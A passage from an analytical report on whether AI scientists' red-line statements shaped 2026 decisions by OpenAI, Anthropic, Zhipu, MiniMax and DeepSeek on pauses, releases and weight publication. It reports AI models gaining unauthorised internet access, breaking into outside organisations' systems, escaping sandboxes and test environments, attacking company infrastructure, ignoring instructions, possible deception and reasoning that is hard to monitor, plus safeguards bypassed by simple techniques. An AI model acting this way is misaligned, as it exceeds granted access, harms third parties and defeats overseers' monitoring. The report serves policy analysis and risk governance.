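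The pause came when OpenAI had good commercial reason to avoid delays. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, which disappointed investors because Anthropic was growing much faster. OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion.

Some online commentators quoted in the same article suspected the pause was marketing, or thought a safety pause could become a cover for training runs that had gone badly. It is hard for outsiders to tell these explanations apart. But Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases, so it mostly affected products with no public launch date.

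In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classified as Critical for cybersecurity (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026). In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and produced working attacks on them. The headline of Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the release to "years of research and big bets", a commercial reason rather than a safety one. Under OpenAI's framework, the release implies that the company's leadership considered the remaining risk sufficiently low.

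By then OpenAI had already begun training a more powerful model. It started on 28 August, ten days after announcing that its largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold.

### The pauses in September and November

OpenAI paused again soon afterwards, from 20 September to 1 October according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The monitoring that OpenAI had added in the summer, or something like it, had led to an internal decision about training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes this earlier pause, although it is sometimes mentioned as the announcement of a November one.

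News coverage in September suggested a different cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents on US government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, placed the decision a few hours after the company disclosed that it was investigating those cases. Both causes may have played a part. The cause matters for judging government pressure, because a company that has just admitted to unexpected activity on federal websites has a strong reason to look careful, regardless of what its monitors found that week.

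OpenAI's November account also describes a slower process for moving a model from research to employee use and then to the public, with a safety review before each step. The company said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. But on 17 November, the day before this account appeared, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated this model Critical for cybersecurity, and High for self-improvement and for biological and chemical capabilities.

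Anthropic's delay is the only decision on the list that affected pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", a sequel to his September essay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported it that day. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

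Amodei also announced in the same essay that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Staff and existing models can keep running experiments and improving methods, so the later run would start from a better position.

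The 14-day wait does better in the same model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are all medians of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

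The estimate covers only capabilities. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk more than two or three days would suggest. But it doesn't give outsiders or governments much extra time to prepare.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether there had been a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later training stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. That is plausible for an outright lie, but less reassuring if the schedule already had a gap that the company could describe as a delay.

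### Which red lines have models crossed?

Of the red lines, models have most clearly reached the one on cyberattacks that a system can carry out alone. OpenAI's own rating is strong evidence that Astra has this ability. The company reserves "Critical" for new routes to severe harm, and its threshold for severe harm is well above the scientists' "serious" losses.

Experts led the tests in which Astra found its browser and operating-system flaws, so those tests don't show whether a model can do this alone. The July incident is better evidence of autonomy, although Astra was not involved, because OpenAI's models broke into five organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) covers a later evaluation that also suggests autonomy, in which models had to find new ways of attacking a well-defended company network. GPT-6.2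 Astra completed all twelve tests. GPT-6 Astra completed eleven before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and an older model used for comparison failed them all.

The Beijing wording concerns what a system is able to do, and by that standard GPT-6.2 Astra has very probably crossed the line, as GPT-6 Astra probably had before it. OpenAI has not described its models in these terms, and IDAIS has not ruled on them. A defender of the companies could say that the networks were simulated, that nobody has reported serious financial losses from the real incidents, and that safeguards stop ordinary customers from using the models this way, but these points do little to show that the models lack the ability.

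Whether GPT-6.2 has crossed the red line on weapons depends on its safeguards. OpenAI rates the model's biological and chemical capabilities High, meaning that without protections it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. That is close to substantially increasing someone's ability to design a weapon, which the Beijing text forbids. But if the filters work, the product may not increase anyone's ability. GPT-6.2 has arguably crossed the line if it applies to the underlying model, but if it applies to the product, the answer depends on how often the filters fail. The second reading fits the text better here, because this line concerns the help that people actually get.

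The companies have probably not crossed the red line on self-improvement, at least as the signers wrote it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight. Amodei wrote in the November essay, as Lifland quotes it, that AI could not yet build its successors "without any human intervention and understanding", but might be able to in the near future. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement but not Critical.

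A company can easily stay within the Beijing line, though, as long as its staff approve the work and take some part in it. The line is meant to keep people in control of the process, and signers who care about that purpose have much less reason to be reassured.

Evidence on deception is mixed. Liu notes that the UK institute's August report described possibly deceptive behaviour by the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. InfoQ reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models. That makes deception harder to rule out, but it doesn't show that the model misleads its makers "consistently", which is the Beijing text's threshold. As for power seeking, the models in the July incidents gained access that nobody had given them, apparently to complete a task. It would be a stretch to call that an undue pursuit of power and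 influence.

Development did not stop at any of these points. The longest suspension with published dates, OpenAI's in September, lasted less than two weeks, and both companies continued other work during their summer pauses. Axios wrote in August that the companies were slowing releases and pausing some work, but that "neither is stopping." The Oxford signers had wanted any system that crosses a line to be shut down immediately, but OpenAI sold access to a model that had very probably crossed one.

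### Do the scientists' texts explain any of these decisions?

A statement binds a company if it changes what the company decides. The Astra release is the most useful case because the Beijing text would have ruled the model out, while OpenAI's framework allowed it with good enough safeguards. OpenAI followed its own rule by improving its safeguards and releasing the model, and nothing suggests that the scientists' stricter rule affected the decision.

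Fable 5 is a similar but weaker case, because it is less certain that the model had the forbidden ability. Anthropic also chose safeguards over keeping the model restricted, although it had already shown with Mythos Preview that it could restrict one. Restricting Mythos Preview in April probably cost Anthropic sales, which is one sign of a binding rule. But there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic gave a red line as the reason, and OpenAI later took similar measures. Both companies have released some models first to selected partners because of the models' hacking abilities. Signatures don't explain this shared practice, since one company employs a signer of two IDAIS texts and the other does not appear on any known IDAIS list.

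The security failures are enough to explain the summer pauses. The companies had lost track of what their models were doing, other organisations had been harmed as a result, and the pauses dealt with exactly that problem. OpenAI's framework added a formal requirement in August. Staff pressure may also have contributed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause.

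The effect of government pressure is harder to judge. In August both companies were going through a voluntary federal review whose details were not public, and Teknisk Ukeblad mentions pressure from politicians and technology experts around the September pause. California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments. News of the lawsuit came in November, after the pauses, but fear of such a case could have influenced the company earlier. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so the risk of a damaged reputation could have influenced them too. Thorbecke suggests that American technology companies may be learning that they can't please investors with products too dangerous to deploy, which would give them a commercial reason for some caution.

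Anthropic's November delay is the decision that these motives seem least able to explain fully. By Amodei's account no incident forced it, and the company may have lost part of its lead as a result. It also affected training, which the Oxford and Venice signers wanted to bring under control. But Amodei attributed the delay to a new standard the company had set for itself, and he cited no red line. He also proposed legislation in the same essay, and a voluntary sacrifice makes such a proposal more persuasive. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. The delay could be an example of the first or the third.

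### The case that the statements changed what companies count as dangerous

The scientists may have influenced the ideas behind these decisions more than the decisions themselves. The best evidence is that the companies' proposals in late 2026 closely resemble what the scientists had asked for two or three years earlier.

In September 2024, the Venice signers asked for safety cases, with expert approval before further training as an option. On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

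Amodei's proposals go further in some respects. He wants risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants the government to be able to block releases, internal use and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. The Oxford signers had asked for something similar in 2023, including proof of safety during training. His proposed speed limit on "full" recursive self-improvement would apply to AI that builds its successors with no human involvement, which closely matches the first item on the Beijing list.

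The ideas could also have reached the companies through individuals. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai texts, and Pachocki signed the Global Call before he had to explain OpenAI's pause. Yoshua Bengio, one of the IDAIS conveners, had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in developing powerful new models. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic's June 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown sounded similar to that letter. Scientists had already made the main options respectable by the time of the July incidents, so company leaders did not have to invent a response.

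This account of influence is plausible, but the resemblance has other explanations. OpenAI presents safety cases as a practice from other safety-critical industries and compares its plans with aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had written a policy on dangerous capabilities before IDAIS first met. And a company whose models have broken into other organisations' systems would know from that experience, without a scientists' statement, that autonomous hacking is dangerous.

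The proposals also leave out the hardest part of the scientists' demand. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspirational "north star". Its documentation would not by itself give an outsider the power to stop a run. Amodei would give the government that power, but he rejects a general halt.

A clear statement from someone who took part in these decisions would make the case that red-line statements influenced them much stronger. Pachocki could give one, since he has signed a call for red lines and helped explain why OpenAI paused. In the remarks Yang reports, he talked about monitoring tools the company had failed to use.

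## What the Chinese signatures at Seoul add

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu (Z.ai) signed at the summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. None appears to have published the safety framework it promised. Zhipu is still the best available test of whether signing red-line statements affects a company's models, because its leaders have signed several of the scientists' statements and its latest model has strong hacking abilities.

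### Who joined and who stayed out

The people behind the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but Zhipu was the only one of them to sign there, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't name the companies or report their answers, so it is unclear which of them declined, if any did so outright, and why. He warns against assuming that the companies weren't interested.

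Most leading Chinese developers have still not signed the Seoul commitments. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists nine that the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis studied in 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax are among the twenty known Seoul signatories, but Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and Tencent are not.

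Signatures by individuals have mostly not led to pledges by their companies. Senior people at ByteDance and StepFun signed IDAIS texts, but neither company joined the Seoul commitments. Zhipu is the only Chinese developer with both kinds of signature.

Singer describes a habit in Chinese policymaking that may be one reason for the hesitation. Beijing often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the foreign one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy at home. In 2023, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit.

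The companies' pledges came in a similar order. Chinese developers made a domestic pledge in December 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed the foreign one two months later. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed only the domestic pledge. None is known to have given a reason, but they may have seen little to gain from a second, stricter promise to a foreign audience.

### The AIIA commitments

The domestic pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium. Seventeen companies signed, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among them. Singer counts sixteen of the seventeen as new to this kind of promise, so the other signatory was apparently Zhipu.

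The AIIA commitments address many of the same topics as the Seoul text and sometimes use identical language, so Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired them. The table is based on his comparison.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Deliberately attack models to find severe threats |
| Limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No comparable focus on thresholds |
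| Response | Say what happens at a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | No comparable promise |
| Organisation | Make someone responsible for meeting the commitments | Build organisational structures for safety |
| Transparency | Explain publicly how the company carries out the commitments; publish a safety framework | Disclose models' abilities, limitations and risks |
| Security | Protect the weights and keep risks below the thresholds | More comprehensive requirements for data and critical infrastructure |
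| Open source | No specific clause | Adopt appropriate safety measures |
| Wider aims | Research into risks; using AI on global problems | The same |

The AIIA text leaves out the parts of the Seoul commitments that most resemble a red line. It doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk or a point at which a company must stop. A developer could find that its model can carry out damaging cyberattacks, disclose this, and release the model anyway without clearly breaking the pledge.

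Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to strengthen the economy. The government was also trying to show companies that it would not overregulate them, because its crackdown on technology firms during the pandemic was still having effects.

The clause on open source is a meaningful addition, since Chinese developers compete best internationally with open-weight models. But outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

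### The state-linked bodies behind the pledge

Officially the AIIA commitments are self-regulation by industry, but the state is closely involved. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which announced them, is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry also guides the AIIA. Companies therefore have reason to read the commitments as a sign of what the ministry wants.

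It may also be a sign of future law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint industry pledge. According to Singer, those recommendations became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Companies renewed the safety pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. AI Frontiers reports that the new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek was absent this time and has not publicly explained why.

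The renewal took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched that February as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, and it mainly represented China in discussions abroad. It could not check whether companies kept their commitments, although CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory do evaluate models.

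CnAISDA connects the scientists with officials and industry. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, one of the IDAIS conveners, and Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Venice signers had asked for such thresholds five months earlier. Their idea had thus reached a body with government backing, but the companies' pledge still had no thresholds.

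### What the signatories and their rivals have published

METR's December 2025 list of published safety frameworks included none of the three Chinese signatories and twelve of the other seventeen. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. But three companies are too few to support a claim about national differences.

METR's list is the best evidence available on MiniMax and 01.AI, because the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade either company. The list is a year old, but neither company is known to have published a framework since.

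MiniMax has nevertheless started to act more like a company with a framework. It launched its M4 model on 3 December 2026 as a hosted service and held back the weights. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026) reports that the company will release them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. MiniMax also reduced some of the model's hacking abilities in the public version and plans a separate edition for approved security researchers.

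MiniMax had good reason to be careful. In its own tests, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks, escaped from a sandbox and attacked the company's infrastructure, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. The Seoul text calls for this kind of assessment. But before the evaluations were finished, MiniMax had already promised to release the weights, and without published thresholds nobody outside the company can tell what result would make it withhold them.

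SemiAnalysis measured a different kind of openness, whether companies publish safety-test results for particular models. It reviewed 857 models that the nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and could match a published result to 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine models, about 1%, had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and some disclosure but no matchable result for the other 13.

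These figures don't directly measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because they start three years before the summit and seven of the nine companies never signed. The totals also don't show whether Zhipu and MiniMax publish more than the others, and a minor variant of a model presumably counts as much as a flagship. Even so, very few results are available at launch, when they would be most useful to outsiders who wanted to question a release.

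Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. There is good evidence that China's testing system extends beyond what companies disclose. CAICT started a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the AIIA to get companies to take part, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Its 2026 programme includes an assessment of how autonomously AI systems write code. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, told ministers at the Seoul summit that at least one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories were testing for threats such as cyberattacks. Academic groups were studying whether models could act autonomously or help with dangerous chemistry and biology.

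Private testing would satisfy some of what the scientists asked for. The Venice signers wanted developers to demonstrate safety to their domestic authorities, which a company can do without telling the public. But the Shanghai signers wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, and unpublished results don't help a foreign government or a rival company decide whether to trust a Chinese developer. Private testing also doesn't excuse a missing framework, because a company can publish its thresholds and planned responses without revealing test results.

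### Did Zhipu publish a safety framework?

The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index, which used evidence collected up to 8 November 2025, listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The July 2026 edition listed it as not published, and no explanation for the change is known.

The July answer is almost certainly right. METR's December 2025 list, compiled weeks after the Institute stopped collecting evidence for the earlier index, did not include Zhipu. AI Frontiers had also found no Chinese signatory that met the commitments. Zhipu could in theory have published a framework and then withdrawn it, but METR would have to have missed the framework.

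The November entry may have been a simple mistake, or it may have counted internal procedures as a published framework. In that edition the Future of Life Institute based its entries for Anthropic and xAI on the companies' questionnaire answers, so a generous description by Zhipu could have led to its entry too. Zhipu does seem to have some procedures, since in July the Institute credited it with meaningful systems for responding to incidents and reducing threats from models used inside the company. But Zhipu has not said publicly which risks it would refuse to accept, and getting companies to do so was the main purpose of the Seoul promise.

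### Zhipu's models and its leaders' signatures

When Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines, the company was so far behind the American leaders that the red lines restricted it little. That had changed by June 2026, when its GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, according to *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026).

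Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under an open-source licence that let anyone download it and use it commercially. Its founder, Tang Jie, defended this approach in an internal memo in July, according to Bloomberg reporting described in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). He argued that frontier AI should stay widely accessible and that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers.

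Tang has a point about oversight, since independent researchers can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission. People defending computer systems can use it too. But the Venice statement he signed also called for automatic shutdown checks, which a developer can't enforce once other people have the weights. And if outside researchers find a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

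The memo also served Zhipu's interests. Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models, and such limits would have hurt Zhipu, which reaches users abroad by giving its models away. Tang may believe the argument, but a commercial motive would have led him to the same conclusion.

A month later Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving this reason for a delay, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

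This is the strongest sign that Zhipu's signatures might have influenced a release. The company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights even though it had published the previous model openly and its founder had just argued for openness. But the weights were apparently out only about a month after the first reports of the delay, since by 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

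The protections may also have become much less effective once the weights were released, because people who download the model can run it without the screening and monitoring. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that restricts its own strongest models, so an independent test of the safeguards would be more convincing.

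The evidence about the model's abilities depends less on a rival. In October the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, the model also repeatedly ignored instructions. Completing a simulated attack once in several attempts doesn't prove that the model could cause serious losses in the real world. But GLM-5.3 has at least part of the ability ruled out by the statement Zhang signed in Beijing, and Zhipu made the model available to everyone.

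There is little evidence that a signature caused the delay. The delay may not have cost Zhipu much, since the company could presumably sell access to GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights. Zhipu spoke of safety in general and is not known to have mentioned the Beijing text or the Seoul commitments. Rivals that never signed at Seoul have also become more cautious. Ma says that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse, and that DeepSeek has published a risk policy.

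Zhipu acted months before most of these companies, which could reflect its leaders' views. But its model was also the most capable at hacking among theirs at the time, so it would have faced the problem first whatever its leaders believed.

Zhang's signature on the Superintelligence Statement is harder to test, because GLM-5.3 is not the kind of system the statement would ban. Zhang can consistently support a ban for everyone and let his company compete while there isn't one, much as Amodei does with a pause. There is no sign that Zhang's signature has changed what Zhipu trains.

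Zhipu's other disclosures are mixed. The Future of Life Institute called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and noted some safety research built into its products. But it found no published specification of how GLM-5 should behave and no clear whistleblowing channel, and it gave the company an F for risk assessment. Zhipu's overall grade fell from D in the winter edition to D- in July.

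### Do the pledges matter if domestic regulation does the work?

A sceptic can make a good case that the pledges are mainly signals to the government and to foreign audiences. Zhipu signed at Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet the Future of Life Institute gave them almost identical grades and said that both largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. It also criticised both companies for leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity". DeepSeek's policy also supports the sceptic's view, because DeepSeek never signed at Seoul but has now published something that Zhipu promised and apparently never delivered.

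Chinese companies also have more reason to watch their regulators than to watch a list of foreign signatories. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a new safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). A benchmark that regulators care about can affect a model's release even if the results stay private.

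But regulation can do this only for the dangers it covers. Chen mentions concerns about data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These are quite different from self-replication or autonomous cyberattacks. Limits on foreign access to Chinese models would reduce some of the danger from open weights, but officials could adopt such limits to protect a national advantage. The models could also remain just as capable and available within China.

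The recent caution among Chinese companies doesn't settle the matter either. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told *Global Times* that companies had tightened disclosure on their own initiative and were setting stricter conditions for releasing frontier models. *Global Times* is a state newspaper and has reason to present Chinese companies as responsible. Still, companies that signed at Seoul and others that didn't, such as Alibaba and Tencent, became more cautious within a few months. This suggests a common cause, such as more dangerous models, criticism of GLM-5.3 or private pressure from officials, rather than the Seoul commitments.

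The signatures add a specific promise that outsiders can check. METR could report that Zhipu had failed to publish a framework because Zhipu had agreed to publish one. No one could make the same complaint about Alibaba, which had made no such promise, and the AIIA pledge is vaguer, so critics have more trouble showing that a company has broken it. So far, though, Zhipu has faced little more than poor ratings from foreign reviewers for breaking its promise.

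The signatures also helped spread a shared vocabulary. Tse cited the five Beijing red lines to ministers at Seoul and proposed an international testing network to show when models were approaching them. The AIIA then borrowed much of the Seoul text. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory evaluated Chinese and foreign models with software from the UK AI Security Institute. Scientists and testing bodies did much of this, so it might have happened without Zhipu's signature. But common thresholds are easier to negotiate when both sides already test for similar dangers with similar tools.

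The company signatures are a more fragile channel between countries. Zhipu's leaders have been unusually willing to join foreign initiatives, and the company answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Political tension limits such contacts. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted the scientists' Beijing meeting, on a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but according to AI Frontiers, it is likely to discourage technical cooperation because its boundaries are unclear.

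The AIIA pledge could have more effect than the Seoul signatures if Chinese regulators turn it into law, as they did with the alliance's earlier recommendations. It covers more of the leading Chinese developers and has a ministry's backing. But regulators would have to add the thresholds, because the companies promised to test their models but didn't agree on any result that would stop a release.

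## How red lines entered DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments but not the Seoul ones, and nobody from the company is on any known list of red-line signers. Yet on 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of a policy that uses red lines to decide which models people may download. According to news accounts, the policy takes these lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and people at both organisations have signed IDAIS statements. This is the best-documented route from the scientists' circle to a company's release rule, although one step is unproven.

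The document's status is uncertain. A day after it appeared, the Chinese news site Guancha noticed that DeepSeek had removed it from its website (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). Other people had saved copies. DeepSeek is not known to have given a reason, and the removal doesn't show that the company has dropped the policy.

### How the policy works

DeepSeek says it will keep releasing open weights. It argues that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and let users keep their data on their own machines (Cheng, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). But downloads and hosted services need separate approvals, so DeepSeek may offer a model on its website and still keep the weights private.

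Before releasing weights, the company goes through these steps:

1. It tests the model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few very powerful ones. Loss of control includes self-replication and self-improvement. In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.
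2. It repeats the tests without the filters that protect its hosted service, which people who download the weights won't have.
3. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, and puts it in a tier from L1 to L3. Each risk area gets its own tier. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, overall benchmark rankings don't decide the matter.
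4. For L2 and L3, it carries out a red-line analysis, which examines how close the remaining risk comes to a level the company considers unacceptable.
5. An ethics committee decides whether to approve the release of any model in L2 or L3.

| Tier in a risk area | How the model compares | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
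| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without hosted filters, consideration of a phased release, committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a safety margin that the company has documented internally |

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. By this standard, removing dangerous material from the training data is better than putting a filter on the website. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

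DeepSeek's risk estimate records how severe and likely each harm is, and how uncertain the estimate is. It also covers what the release would add to existing risk, alone and cumulatively. The cumulative effect matters because a series of small additions can do as much damage as one large one.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy also requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases.

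### A hypothetical model in the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek wants to publish the weights of a new model, X. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability. A real comparison would use several tests and a lot of judgement.

| Risk area | Model X | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 50 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 40 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
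| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 50 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 66 | 48 | 64 | L3 |

X is behind the best closed model in three areas, but its result on loss of control is enough to block the release of its weights unless DeepSeek can show a safety margin.

If testers find that X can copy itself to another server when someone gives it the password to a cloud computing account, the analysts look at where people would run X, where the threat would come from and which abilities make the harm possible. If X regularly gets stuck and needs a person's help, they may conclude that X is still some distance from the red line. They record their reasons, and the committee can approve the release if X also meets the L2 conditions on cyberattacks.

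If X copies itself without help in most attempts, that argument is much harder to make, and DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private. It could still sell access to X if the hosted service passed its separate assessment. It could also try to train the ability out of X and rerun the tests.

If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70 on loss of control, X falls from L3 to L1 in that area. X has not changed, but it is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek therefore no longer needs a red-line analysis of X's ability to copy itself.

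The August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro would probably have been classed as L1 in every area. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area tested. The policy would have required little beyond an ordinary assessment for that model. Its stricter conditions apply only when DeepSeek catches up with its rivals in at least one dangerous area.

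### Where the red lines come from

Guancha reports that DeepSeek's red-line analysis refers to version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The analysis uses five types of red line across the four risk areas. It defines each type by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that enable the harm. The Chinese verb translated here as "refers to" is fairly loose, so DeepSeek may have adapted the lines as well as borrowing them.

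The first version of the framework, from July 2025, set red lines at intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" before them, much like the early-warning thresholds that the Venice signers had requested ten months earlier. The developer of a model in the red zone would have to suspend development, deployment or both. DeepSeek's policy is narrower, because its tiers determine what the company releases and don't require it to stop training.

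When the laboratory applied the first version to real models, it tested for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception. Of the five Beijing red lines, all but power seeking closely match one of these dangers. This is weak evidence that the tests drew on the red lines, because American companies had published similar lists by then.

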